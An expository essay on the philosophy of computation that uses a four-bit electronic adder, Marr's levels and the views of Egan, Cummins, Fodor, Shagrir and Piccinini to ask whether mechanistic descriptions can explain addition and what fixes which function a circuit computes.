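# Can a description of neurons explain addition?

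## The question and the levels at which addition can be described

A person, a pocket calculator and a language model (a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue any text it is given) can all answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. Each has a physical description, in which cells, voltages or stored values change other cells, voltages or values until an answer appears. Each also has an everyday description, which is that it added two numbers. How the physical description relates to the everyday one is an old problem in the philosophy of mind and cognitive science. Addition is a good test case because nobody disputes the mathematics and engineers know every physical step in some of the machines that do it.

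Addition can be described at three levels, which the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called the physical, the syntactic and the semantic, as McClamrock reports in *Marr's Three Levels* (1991). At the physical level, pressing a calculator's keys closes contacts, which raise the voltage on some wires and leave it low on others. Those voltages switch transistors, and certain segments of the display darken. This description doesn't mention numbers. At the syntactic level, addition on paper is a matter of writing marks according to rules. To add 68 and 57, a person writes a 5 below the 8 and the 7, and a small 1 at the top of the next column. For the 6, the 5 and the small 1, the person writes 12, so the bottom row reads 125. Someone who had never heard of numbers could do this from a table of which marks go with which. The semantic level concerns quantities. Sixty-eight and fifty-seven make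 one hundred and twenty-five, however anyone writes them. For a brain, the physical description starts from cells that excite or inhibit other cells. It is harder to say whether anything in a brain counts as a mark.

A number is an abstract quantity, and a numeral is any mark or state that stands for it, so "6", "six" and the binary 0110 are three numerals for one number. Machinery handles only numerals. The philosopher Frances Egan makes the same distinction more generally in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*. She separates a vehicle, which is the physical state that carries a content, from the content, which is what the state stands for. On her account, a representation has effects only through its vehicle. A mechanistic description lists a system's physical or structural parts, what they do and how they affect one another, and leaves out what any of them stands for. The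 story about marks is also mechanistic, as long as it identifies the marks by shape and position. A semantic description says what the states stand for, for example that one represents 6 and another represents 8.

Egan also gives a condition for a physical system to compute addition. There must be a mapping from types of physical state to numbers such that the states for *n* and *m* together cause the state for *n* + *m*. She divides this mapping into a realization function, which sorts physical states into vehicles, and an interpretation function, or labelling, which assigns a number to each vehicle. If one vehicle stands for 2 and another for 3, together they must cause the vehicle that stands for 5. The physical states are causally related, and so, more abstractly, are the vehicles, but the numbers 2, 3 and 5 are related only mathematically.

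### Marr's cash register

The neuroscientist David Marr, who worked on vision, thought that fully understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at several levels. In an August 1976 working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, he listed four levels. By 1982 he had settled on three, which he explained using the example of a supermarket cash register.

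Marr's top level, which he called computational theory, covers what the device does and why. The register adds, so it takes the pair (3, 4) to 7. It adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which goods reach the cashier should make no difference, and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Marr said that these four rules mathematically define addition, but clock arithmetic obeys them too. On a twelve-hour dial 10 + 5 = 3, order and grouping make no difference, zero changes nothing, and every step forward has a step that undoes it. The same is true of a register whose four wheels roll over from 9999 to 0000. Excluding these cases requires another rule, for instance that a one-cent item always takes the bill to the next whole number of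 cents and never back to one it has passed. In a shop it does no harm that the four rules fail to single out addition, but the philosopher Saul Kripke built a puzzle on a similar gap, using an invented operation, "quus", that agrees with addition on every sum a person has so far worked out.

The middle level specifies a representation for the inputs and outputs and an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure, for getting from one to the other. The choice of representation affects what the algorithm has to do. Adding 68 and 57 in decimal takes two carries. In binary, the same addition is 1000100 + 0111001 = 1111101, which needs no carrying because the two numerals never have a 1 in the same column. Decimal also makes powers of 10 easy to recognize and powers of 2 hard to recognize, while binary does the reverse.

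The bottom level is the material that carries out the algorithm. A child with a pencil and the transistors in a register may follow the same algorithm, and Marr mentions a noughts-and-crosses program that two enthusiasts built from a wooden construction set. He held that the levels constrain one another only loosely and that the top one matters most for understanding, just as studying feathers without aerodynamics will not explain how birds fly.

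Numbers therefore enter Marr's scheme at the top level. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, point out that calling a machine an adder already implies that its inputs and outputs represent numbers. The middle level specifies only whether the notation is Arabic, Roman or binary. They also think most readers neglect Marr's "why", the question of why a system computes the function it does. Their example is a brainstem network in cats, monkeys and goldfish that converts signals about the eye's velocity into signals about its position. It does this by integrating, or keeping a running sum over time. A network that factorized numbers instead would point the eyes the wrong way. Integration works because the eye's change of position is the running sum of its velocity, so the relation among the neural signals mirrors a relation in the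 eye.

### Levels of parts and wholes

Neuroscientists also use "level" in another sense, which is easy to confuse with the first. In *Levels*, Craver describes levels of mechanisms, in which one thing is at a lower level than another if it is a working part of it. For example, a rat learning a maze uses its hippocampus, a brain region that forms a sort of map. The hippocampus changes the strength of connections between its cells, and particular receptor molecules in those cells contribute to the change. The receptors are components of the cells, which are components of the hippocampus, which is a component of the rat. These levels apply only within one mechanism, so a part of the kidney is neither above the hippocampus nor below it.

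Craver, by contrast, reads Marr's levels as three descriptions of the same whole, and Bechtel and Shagrir likewise call them levels of analysis, as opposed to levels of organization. An algorithm is not a component of a cash register in the way that a transistor is. An investigator who opens the case and finds transistors has gone down one of Craver's levels, but has not moved from describing numbers to describing voltages. One can describe a single transistor semantically (its state stands for 1) and the entire calculator physically.

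Keeping the two apart answers at least one bad argument, that a brain cannot add because no cell in it can. Wholes routinely do what their parts cannot. Craver gives the example of two toothpicks laid crosswise, which make a lever although neither is a lever alone. Another of his examples is a bigger problem for a purely mechanistic account. A procedure for subtraction can also be used to divide, because the logarithm of a quotient is the difference of the logarithms. If a device subtracts 1 from 3 and gets 2, then for a user who reads its states as powers of two, it is dividing 8 by 2 and getting 4. The device works the same way internally under both readings, and Craver says that what it computes depends on its context.

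### Three questions about one machine

The question of determinacy is whether the mechanism settles which function a system computes. Bechtel and Shagrir discuss a pocket calculator whose symbols nobody understands. Other researchers had observed that someone would work out the calculator's procedures much sooner after realizing that it adds. Bechtel and Shagrir see this observation as in Marr's spirit, then ask how anyone realizes that the calculator adds when it might be computing something else. For brains, they propose looking at the surroundings, as with the eye, though they think Marr was too optimistic about how often the surroundings make the answer clear.

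A further question is whether the mechanism can explain the capacity to add without any mention of content. A full list of a calculator's physical transitions would predict everything it displays, but would not explain well why it agrees with an abacus. Bechtel and Shagrir argue that scientists want principles of organization that hold across very different parts, and that the details of one device do not supply them. That seems right, but it is an argument for abstraction, and an abstract description need not mention content. Their example is a circuit in which X and Y inhibit each other. Biologists find it in networks of genes, where it can act as a switch that takes a strong signal to turn on and stays on until the signal has fallen well below that strength. The diagram of the circuit leaves out both what X and Y are made of and what, if anything, they stand for.

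A better argument for content starts from the thing that needs explaining. "It can add" is already a semantic description. When Egan published her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* (2026), a reader objected, roughly, that a theorist who sets out to explain a cognitive capacity has begun from an interpretation, so content cannot be an optional addition to a neutral causal theory. Egan answered that theorists do describe their targets in terms of content, but that it does not follow that the explanation contains any. She is right about the logic. People first identified heat by how it feels, and the theory of molecular motion does not mention feelings. With addition, however, someone still has to say which states count as sums, and they mention numbers when they do. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether that step is part of the explanation or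 only part of describing its target.

The remaining question is whether content itself makes a causal difference. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske's example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words mean something, but the glass would break even if they were nonsense. A voltage that stands for 6 seems very similar, since it switches the next transistor because it is high, whatever anyone takes it to mean. Dretske thought that in other cases meaning does help explain what happens, and that it can do so only by being causally relevant. It may be relevant through a system's history. Engineers, evolution or training may have kept certain wiring because its states tracked quantities. Content would then help explain why the wiring exists, even if it doesn't help explain the next change in voltage.

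The answers can differ. The physical facts could determine exactly which function a machine computes even if its content had no causal effect.

### Levine's explanatory gap

The phrase "explanatory gap" comes from a different problem, that of conscious experience, which Levine (1983) discussed in *Materialism and Qualia*. He compared the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre, with the statement that heat is the motion of molecules. Kripke had argued that such identities, if true, are true in every possible world. He concluded that the first statement must be false, because pain without C-fibres is conceivable and nobody can explain away its apparent possibility. Levine concluded only that materialism, even if true, leaves the connection between C-fibres and the feeling of pain unintelligible. On his view, once chemistry and physics show how moving molecules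 expand the mercury in a thermometer and do the other things people associate with heat, there is nothing more about heat to understand. The firing of C-fibres similarly explains a good deal about pain, such as why a person pulls away from a sharp object. But it does not explain why pain feels the way it does, because nothing about the firing suits that feeling better than some other.

So Levine held that physical science can explain causal roles. If a state stands for a number just by playing the right causal role, then addition, like heat, leaves no gap of the kind Levine described. If one causal role fits several numbers or several functions, then the role does not settle which one is meant. That missing fact is not a feeling, since the whole difficulty arises even for a calculator, which presumably feels nothing. Facts about a machine's users, history or surroundings might settle what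 its states mean, whereas it is hard to see how any such fact would tell an investigator what pain is like.

A cognitive kind or process is multiply realizable, as Polger defines the term in *Multiple Realizability* (2024), if it has, actually or possibly, more than one relevantly different physical realizer. His example is memory, which the hippocampus realizes in people and structures called mushroom bodies realize in bees. From the 1960s on, many philosophers inferred that psychology could not reduce to neuroscience, since no single physical kind matches the psychological one. Critics replied that the various realizers may share a physical property after all, or that explaining a capacity never required a one-to-one match. The second reply has some force for addition, because the fact that an abacus also adds is no reason to think that an account of transistors fails to explain how a calculator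 adds.

One kind of fact supervenes on another when nothing can differ in the first without differing in the second. Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, gives the example of a dollar bill. The shapes on the paper supervene on the arrangement of the ink, but its being a dollar does not, since a perfect counterfeit has the same ink in the same places. Whether it is a dollar depends on wider facts, including who printed it and where. The meaning of a calculator's display may well depend on wider facts too. Bennett warns, though, that supervenience alone explains very little. Because 2 + 2 = 4 could not have been false, it supervenes on anything, including the colour of someone's T-shirt. The arithmetical truth that 68 + 57 = 125 likewise does not depend on any machine, but the contingent fact that a particular machine adds still needs an explanation.

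### The main answers

Philosophers have given four main answers, and each comes in several versions.

- Mechanism is enough: a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to process states according to a rule, whatever those states mean or are made of. Fuentes, in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, defends a version of this view, which Gualtiero Piccinini developed.
- Content is indispensable: what a system computes depends in part on what its states stand for, as Oron Shagrir holds.
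- Content is a useful gloss: the causal theory does the explaining, and talk of representation connects it with the capacity that people wanted to understand. This is Egan's view.
- No physical process really adds: a finite mechanism at best imitates addition.

The boundaries are less clear than the list suggests. Piccinini requires computing mechanisms to have functions in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood. This keeps planets and stomachs from counting as computers, but it brings in facts about goals. Shagrir notes in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that Egan includes mathematical content in the theory itself and excludes only more specific content, such as an edge in a visual scene. That distinction matters for vision, but it excludes almost nothing for an adder, whose only content is numbers. For adders, Egan seems to hold that mapping neurons or voltages to addends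 and sums is a compact way of describing how the causes are organized, and that there is little point in asking whether the states *really* represent numbers.

### Neurons, biological and artificial

A biological neuron is a cell that receives chemical signals from other cells, mostly at junctions called synapses. Some signals excite it and others inhibit it. When their combined effect pushes the voltage across its membrane past a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse down a long fibre. The pulse typically triggers the release of chemicals onto the next cells. Researchers who record from single neurons mostly count these pulses.

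An artificial neuron is a small calculation inside a computer program. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight set during training, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total, such as turning every negative total into zero. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the total is −2 and the output is 0. This output is the neuron's activation for that input, and the word also covers the outputs of a group of neurons. A layer is a set of neurons that work in parallel on the outputs of earlier layers. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or short runs of digits, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. After many layers, it produces a score for every token that might come next. The computer performs an enormous number of additions in this process, but they are not the addition in question, because the model does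 the same kind of arithmetic when it answers "Paris" to a question about France as when it answers 125 to an addition problem.

Observation alone shows only that an activation correlates with a number. To test whether the activation has any effect, researchers use an intervention, in which they deliberately change an internal state and see what changes downstream. They might set one neuron's activation to zero, or replace it with its value from a different sum, and check whether the answer changes. Electrical stimulation can play a similar role in a brain. Every such intervention acts on a vehicle. Relabelling instead changes what a state represents, at least on views that let users fix its meaning. If users decide that a high voltage will now mean 0, every voltage in the machine stays the same.

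## An electronic adder, from voltages to numbers

An electronic adder is made of gates, small circuits of transistors whose output voltage depends on their input voltages. In one common family of five-volt chips, any input above 2 volts acts as high and any input below 0.8 volts acts as low, so small fluctuations don't affect the next gate. Five gates make a cell with three input wires (A, B and carry) and two output wires (carry and sum). The three inputs have eight possible combinations of high (H) and low (L).

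| Voltages in: A, B, carry | Voltages out: carry, sum | In bits | In numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L L L | L L | 0 0 0 → 0 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
| L L H | L H | 0 0 1 → 0 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |
| L H L | L H | 0 1 0 → 0 1 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |
| L H H | H L | 0 1 1 → 1 0 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| H L L | L H | 1 0 0 → 0 1 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |
| H L H | H L | 1 0 1 → 1 0 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| H H L | H L | 1 1 0 → 1 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
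| H H H | H H | 1 1 1 → 1 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

In terms of voltages, the sum wire goes high when an odd number of input wires are high, and the outgoing carry wire goes high when at least two are. The numbers in this description only count wires, just as the number in "five volts" only measures a voltage. The description includes no claim that any wire stands for a number.

Engineers write 1 for high and 0 for low, and call the cell a full adder and its table a truth table. If C is the incoming carry and ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is 1", the outputs are:

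- sum = A ⊕ B ⊕ C
- carry out = (A and B) or (C and (A ⊕ B))

When all three inputs are 1, A ⊕ B is 0, so the sum is 0 ⊕ 1 = 1. The carry is also 1, because A and B are both 1. The five gates carry out the operations in the formulas. Two compute ⊕, two compute "and", and one computes "or". The wire for A ⊕ B is used for both the sum and the carry.

A four-bit adder is four of these cells in a row. Each cell's outgoing carry wire is the next cell's incoming carry wire, and the first cell's incoming carry stays low. That leaves eight input wires, which can have 256 patterns, and five output wires: the four sum wires and the last carry wire.

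### Six plus seven

Suppose someone sets the A wires, from cell 4 down to cell 1, to low, high, high, low, and the B wires to low, high, high, high. If all the carry wires start low, the sum wires first settle at low, low, low, high. Cells 2 and 3 each have two high inputs, so their outgoing carry wires go high. An instant later, these carries turn the sum wires of cells 3 and 4 high. The last carry stays low, so the five output wires, starting with that carry, are low, high, high, low, high.

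In bits, 0110 and 0111 go in and 01101 comes out. Applying the truth table cell by cell, from right to left, gives the same result:

| Cell | A | B | Carry in | Sum | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the cells are read as a number, their place values are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the last carry is worth 16. So 0110 stands for 4 + 2 = 6, and 0111 for 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. To add them, we start with the ones, which give 1. The two 2s make 4, which leaves nothing in the twos place and carries a 4. With the two 4s already there, that makes 12, which leaves a 4 and carries an 8. The answer is 8 + 4 + 1 = 13.

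The wires briefly carried 00001, which stands for 1, and nobody would call that a mistake, so the labelling has to specify when to read the wires as well as how.

One example doesn't prove that the circuit adds, but a short argument covers all 256 cases. Every row of the truth table obeys the equation

A + B + C = 2 × (carry out) + sum.

If we multiply each cell's equation by the cell's place value and add the four equations, the carries between cells cancel, because a carry is worth the same leaving one cell as entering the next. The resulting equation shows that the two input numbers add up to the output number.

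### Cummins and the square

Machinery handles only numerals, so it is not obvious how a function on numbers could describe it. Cummins (1989), in *Interpretational Semantics*, answers by distinguishing between satisfying a function and instantiating it. A device satisfies a function if the function's inputs and outputs are themselves states of the device. The adder satisfies a function from eight voltages to five. It instantiates addition because a labelling maps the input voltages to pairs of numbers and the output voltages to their sums.

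```
numbers      6, 7  ------- addition ------->  13
              ^                               ^
              | labelling                     | labelling
              |                               |
voltages   LHHL, LHHH  ---- circuit ---->   LHHLH
```

The bottom span is a causal process that the gates and their wiring explain completely. It is all an engineer needs to explain why these five wires ended up at these voltages. The top span is only arithmetic and involves no causal process, but explaining why the device is an adder requires it too, along with the labelling and the argument about cancelling carries, which guarantees that the two routes round the square always end at the same number.

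Cummins thinks there is no further fact about what the machine's states represent. He grants that in one sense it adds because it represents numbers, but thinks it more important that it represents numbers because it adds. His evidence is that people can mislabel a calculator's buttons or cross the wires of its display. If a display state meant five just because it looks like a "5", no wiring could count as wrong. An archaeologist who dug up an adding machine with unfamiliar markings would have to look for a labelling under which its behaviour was addition.

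Not every rule counts as a labelling. Suppose someone wants to call the four-bit adder a multiplier. Both 6 + 7 and 5 + 8 produce 01101, but the products are 42 and 40, so no fixed label for 01101 will work. The interpreter would have to ignore the output and multiply the inputs himself. Cummins calls this cheating. He wanted to allow only "direct" labellings, where the system does the calculation, but he admitted that he couldn't define directness. A big enough lookup table can hide a calculation, and some legitimate labellings are hard to use, such as those for an adding machine that works in base 3. He also had no general account of what is wrong with reading a calculator's "5" as Richard Nixon. He assumed that a solution exists, since the ordinary explanation of adding machines is correct and presupposes one. That assumption is reasonable for adding machines, but it gives little guidance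 for a system whose function is in dispute. He also accepted that a system can have more than one good labelling.

Another objection is that labellings are too easy to find. *On Facing up to the Semantic Challenge* discusses a version from the philosopher Rick Grush, who asked what separates a system that computes from one whose changes merely follow a computable rule. The solar system follows such rules, but hardly anyone thinks it computes its orbits. Cummins agrees that it doesn't. On his account, a system computes a function by satisfying it through a series of steps, each of which it performs directly, with the result of one step triggering the next. The adder meets this requirement, since each cell's carry is an input to its neighbour. But a weather system might meet it too, since it also develops in stages, so requiring steps probably isn't enough to answer Grush.

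### Formal rules and the meanings they respect

The bottom span runs without the top, a fact the philosopher Jerry Fodor named the formality condition. His 1980 paper on "methodological solipsism", which Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*, argued that computational processes operate on representations only through their form, roughly their shape. One can specify a formal operation without mentioning truth, reference or meaning. Fodor conceded that the idea was partly metaphorical. Rotating an image, for instance, counts as formal although images have no grammar.

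In the adder, a difference in content can affect what happens only if there is also a difference in voltage. The circuit responds differently to 6 and 7 because their numerals differ on one wire. It responds the same way to six apples and six pounds, so a designer who wants it to distinguish them has to add a wire. Whether a numeral is accurate makes no difference either. The adder produces 01101 whether 0110 came from a careful count of six or from a jammed switch. Fodor's example is Terry Winograd's program, which answered questions about toy blocks and moved them around on request, although the blocks existed only as data in the computer's memory. Fodor said that all the program's beliefs were false, yet it ran exactly as it would have if the blocks had been real.

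The philosopher John Haugeland explained why it is no accident that the outputs are right in *Semantic engines* (1981), his introduction to the same collection. A semantic engine is a device that manipulates sentences purely by their shape, but does so as someone who understood them would. Lecture notes from NPTEL, an Indian online teaching programme, quote his motto: "If you take care of syntax, semantics will take care of itself."

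In the adder, taking care of the syntax means choosing gates that obey the equation for the full adder. Suppose a technician replaces the "or" gate in cell 2 with an "and" gate. The gate's two inputs are never both high, so no carry leaves the cell. The inputs 0110 and 0111 now produce 01001, or 9. The electrons still obey the same laws, and a list of voltages for the altered circuit is neither better nor worse than a list for the original. Only the numerical description makes it easy to state the pattern, which is that the answer is 4 too low whenever a sum needs a carry out of the twos place.

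Meaning plays no part in how one voltage leads to the next, but it can still help explain the wiring. Here an engineer wanted sums and saw that an "or" gate would preserve them while an "and" gate would not. A follower of Fodor can correctly reply that the engineer's thoughts are themselves formal processes in a brain, so the same question about meaning comes up again there. That doesn't cast doubt on the explanation of the wiring, but it does mean that nobody can complete a general account of meaning by studying adders.

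### Borrowed meaning

One objection to giving the engineer such a large part is that if the voltages stand for numbers only because people arranged it, perhaps the people do the adding and the machine only helps. The philosopher John Searle made the general point in 1980 that a computer's symbols have meaning only for its users. Fred Dretske made a similar case in *Machines and the Mental* (1985) and applied it to arithmetic in *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986). He denied that computers deal with numerical information in the true sense, because symbols are information only if they have some relevance for whatever manipulates them.

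The philosopher Larry Hauser replied to both men in an essay about his pocket calculator, the first paper in Hauser and Rapaport's *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (2005). He suspected that Searle's objection was really about consciousness. If a person differs from a calculator only in that calculating feels like something to the person, then nobody can check whether it feels like something to anyone but themselves. This makes the objection hard to use, but it doesn't show that the objection is false.

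Dretske's version, which doesn't depend on consciousness, requires at least some of a machine's symbols to be real signs of the conditions they signify, as a person's word "dog" is causally linked to the sight and sound of dogs. Hauser thought this too demanding even for people. Someone blind from birth can know that fire engines are red, and the words in Helen Keller's books presumably meant something to her. Numbers fit Dretske's requirement even less well, because nobody perceives the number six or is causally affected by it. Perhaps understanding numerals takes only an ability to count things. But a calculator can count key presses or passes through a loop, so Hauser thought it met that standard.

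The four-bit adder still doesn't qualify. It has no keys, loops or memory, and it counts nothing. An engineer could connect its inputs to two counters that advance whenever a coin drops through a slot. The pattern 0110 would then regularly accompany six coins, which is the sort of link Dretske wanted, but the adder itself would be unchanged. If the coins give the adder's states original meaning, that meaning belongs to the larger arrangement, and the states lose it when the counters are disconnected.

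Cummins's mislabelled buttons show that users can't make a machine's states mean whatever they like, but not that the states have original meaning, which Cummins didn't claim. He called his notion s-representation, with "s" for simulation, and said that it was very different from the content of a thought. As for who lends the meaning, Miłkowski (2017), in *The False Dichotomy Between Causal Realization and Semantic Computation*, points out that someone who thinks PowerPoint is a word processor is mistaken. That might be different if a whole society used it to write letters. So what an artefact is for depends partly on its users, but one user can still be wrong about it.

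Borrowed meaning therefore seems to be enough for a machine to count as adding. Dretske can insist on a stricter sense of "add", but it doesn't help anyone predict, build or repair an adder. His objection matters much more when someone uses the adder as a model of the brain. *On Facing up to the Semantic Challenge* notes that a theorist can appeal to a designer's intentions for a machine, but not when giving a naturalistic account of what brain states mean.

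### Egan's division of labour

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan accepts the square and asks how much of it belongs to the explanation. She calls an account of the mathematical function "function-theoretic" and places it in the theory proper, along with the algorithm, the structures it works on and some general facts about the normal environment. She uses "cognitive content" for what the states are about in the world, such as the position of a hand. This content belongs only to the gloss, and theorists choose it partly for convenience.

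One of Egan's examples is a model of reaching, in which the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's to work out which way to move the hand. A sailor who knows the positions of the ship and a buried treasure relative to the home port can set a course by the same subtraction. Describing the brain's task as subtraction places it in a class that mathematicians already understand well, without referring to hands. Egan also imagines a visual mechanism whose states correlate with the edges of objects on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an exact duplicate correlate with shadows. A textbook for both planets would have to describe the mechanism as representing "edgedows", a term as scientifically legitimate as "edge" but inconvenient for readers on either planet.

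The adder fits this division well. One copy could sit in a shop till like Marr's, adding pence, and another in a goods lift, adding the weights of two crates in kilograms. Swapping the copies changes what 0110 is about, from six pence to six kilograms, but leaves the gates, the truth table and the proof unchanged. Errors divide in the same way. If the till registers a metal washer as a penny, the adder may correctly add 6 and 7 while the bill is a penny out, which is a mistake only relative to the till's job. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* (2025) argues against Egan that content is part of the explanation in some areas of neuroscience. If so, the evidence will have to come from brains, because pence and kilograms explain nothing about the adder's cells.

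It is harder to decide where the numbers belong. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan writes that the states of a computing mechanism have their mathematical contents essentially, though she adds that theorists have practical reasons for describing mechanisms this way. In lecture slides, Egan (2018) recommends straightforward realism about mathematical contents and holds that a brain computes in the same literal sense as a hand calculator. In her summary of her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, she instead emphasizes that attributing content to mental states is always a practical matter, and that mathematical content is simply a consequence of describing a mechanism as computing a function.

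Kirchhoff objects that the mathematical content in Egan's account is literally true only of the theorist's model, not of the system it models. Egan replies in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* that such a model is meant to specify, abstractly, how the causes in the system are organized. Shagrir also objects to Egan's account, arguing that if the theory gives no basis for choosing between rival labellings of the same mechanism, then its mathematical content is only a gloss too.

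To say of the adder with the wrong gate that "its answers are 4 too low" can mean that its outputs stand for the wrong numbers. It can also mean only that, when the output patterns are listed in a fixed order, the faulty circuit produces the pattern four places before the one the original circuit would have produced. On this weaker reading, the numbers measure the patterns, as they measure voltages, and no pattern has to stand for anything. This reading predicts every output just as well, and it fits Egan's idea that the mathematics describes how the causes are organized.

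The weaker reading leaves out the fact that the circuit is faulty. A pattern four places early is an error only if the circuit was supposed to add. Egan's slides confine correctness and mistakes to the gloss. But an adder on a workbench, not connected to any coins or crates, can have a bad gate and give a wrong answer, even though its states are not about anything in the world that a gloss could mention. So either the numbers are part of the gloss after all, or the theory proper already includes a standard of correctness.

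## One circuit that computes different functions under different labels

Whether an adder's answer is correct depends on which voltage counts as 1. Engineers usually let high mean 1, but some use negative logic, in which low means 1. Suppose we take the four-bit adder with its first carry wire held low and swap the labels without changing any voltage. The pattern that meant 6 + 7 = 13 then means something else.

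| Wires | Voltages | High means 1 | Low means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | L H H L | 0110 = 6 | 1001 = 9 |
| B | L H H H | 0111 = 7 | 1000 = 8 |
| First carry | L | 0 | 1 |
| Output | L H H L H | 01101 = 13 | 10010 = 18 |

Nine and eight make 17. The extra 1 comes from the first carry wire, which is still low and therefore now stands for 1.

The same thing happens with every input. Swapping the labels turns each 0 into a 1 and each 1 into a 0, so the old and new readings of a four-bit pattern always add up to 1111, which is 15. A pattern that stood for *a* now stands for 15 − *a*. The output has five places, so a pattern that stood for *s* now stands for 31 − *s*. If *x* = 15 − *a* and *y* = 15 − *b* are the new readings of the inputs, the new reading of the output is

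31 − (*a* + *b*) = 31 − (15 − *x*) − (15 − *y*) = *x* + *y* + 1.

The new labels also change the function each gate computes. An "and" gate's output is high only when both inputs are high. Under the new labels, its output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, which makes it an "or" gate. Each "or" gate likewise becomes an "and" gate, and a ⊕ gate now gives 1 when its inputs match. But each whole cell is still a full adder, because exchanging H and L throughout its truth table gives the same eight rows in a different order. The extra 1 comes entirely from the wire that stays low, which now represents 1.

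Chip makers take advantage of this symmetry. National Semiconductor's *54F/74F283 4-Bit Binary Full Adder with Fast Carry* (1994), the data sheet for a commercial adder, lists one set of voltages that reads as 10 + 9 = 19 under one convention and 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 under the other. It instructs users who don't need the first carry to connect it to low voltage if high means 1, and to high voltage if low means 1. Wired either way, the chip computes *x* + *y* under the intended convention and *x* + *y* + 1 under the other.

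The swapped labels can also fit real quantities. Suppose the adder's inputs come from counters on two coin tubes that hold 15 coins each, and both tubes empty into a box that holds 31. With six coins in one tube and seven in the other, the first labelling gives the number of coins, 6 + 7 = 13. The second gives the number of empty spaces, which is nine in one tube, eight in the other, and 18 in the box once the coins are in it. The 18 is one more than 9 + 8 because the box holds one more coin than the two tubes together.

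More unusual labels turn the adder into a multiplier, much as they turned Craver's subtracting device into a divider. Cummins's objection, that one output would need two different labels, doesn't apply if the inputs get new labels too. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir let each numeral *n* stand for 2ⁿ. The inputs 6 and 7 then stand for 64 and 128, and the output 13 stands for 8192, their product. A slide rule likewise multiplies by adding lengths. The paper calls this interpretative indeterminacy, because the sorting of physical states into types stays fixed while the values of the types change. In functional indeterminacy, the sorting itself can change.

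### Shagrir's case for content

*Individuation Without Representation* (Dewhurst, 2016) describes a gate that the philosopher Mark Sprevak used to argue that computation requires representation. The gate outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. It is an "and" gate if 5 volts stands for 1, and an "or" gate if 5 volts stands for 0. Sprevak concluded that nobody can say which computation the gate performs without at least specifying which voltage stands for 1 and which for 0.

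Shagrir's example in *The Nature of Physical Computation* is harder to dismiss as only a change of names. His gates distinguish three voltage ranges, low (L), medium (M) and high (H). Gate P outputs H if both inputs are H, L if both are L, and M otherwise. Gate Q outputs H if exactly one input is H, L if both are L, and M otherwise. Someone who wants only two digits has to group M with either L or H.

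| Inputs | P, Q | Only H is 1 | M and H are both 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, H | H, M | 1, 1 → 1 0 | 1, 1 → 1 1 |
| H, M | M, H | 1, 0 → 0 1 | 1, 1 → 1 1 |
| H, L | M, H | 1, 0 → 0 1 | 1, 0 → 1 1 |
| M, M | M, M | 0, 0 → 0 0 | 1, 1 → 1 1 |
| M, L | M, M | 0, 0 → 0 0 | 1, 0 → 1 1 |
| L, L | L, L | 0, 0 → 0 0 | 0, 0 → 0 0 |

If only H is 1, P is an "and" gate, Q is an "exclusive or" (⊕) gate, and together they add two one-digit binary numbers. If M is also 1, both are "or" gates and the pair doesn't add, since inputs of 1 and 0 give 11, which is three in binary. Swapping 0 and 1 can't turn one of these circuits into the other.

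Shagrir uses such devices to argue that a physical system can implement several automata at once, and that which one counts as its computation can vary with the context. An automaton is an abstract machine defined by its states and the rules for moving between them. Since the voltages are the same in every context, something else must determine which automaton counts. Shagrir proposes that it is content, meaning what the voltages stand for. If L and M both stand for zero and H stands for one, the pair of gates is an adder.

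His claim is narrower than it may sound. He agrees that the circuit runs without regard to meaning, and that whether it implements an automaton does not depend on meaning. A change of content does not always change the computation, because the computation depends on which voltages have the same content. If L and M both mean "apple" and H means "orange", replacing the two fruits with two colours does not change the computation, since L and M still share a content that H lacks.

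The coin tubes raise a difficulty for this argument, because the voltages correlate perfectly with both the number of coins and the number of spaces. Content can settle whether the circuit computes *x* + *y* or *x* + *y* + 1 only if something else has already settled whether the voltages represent coins or spaces. The obvious candidate is what someone or something uses the output for, and Piccinini thinks such facts can settle which function the circuit computes without appeal to content.

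### Piccinini's wider mechanism

Piccinini (2008) holds in *Computation without Representation* that functional properties identify computational states, and that a mechanistic explanation can specify those properties without mentioning meaning. He accepts that facts outside a circuit help determine what it computes. These may be a computer's connections to a keyboard and display, or a brain's connections to sense receptors and muscles.

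In his comment on Egan, Shagrir describes a gate that takes input from two touch sensors and controls an arm. The gate's output is low only when both inputs are low. In one arrangement, touch sends a high voltage and a high output moves the arm, so touching either sensor moves it. In the other, touch sends a low voltage and a low output moves the arm, so the arm moves only if both sensors are touched. The same gate acts as "or" in the first case and "and" in the second. Shagrir thinks that what the voltages represent explains the difference. Egan replied in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the relevant outside facts are causal, and that explaining what the arm does doesn't require representation.

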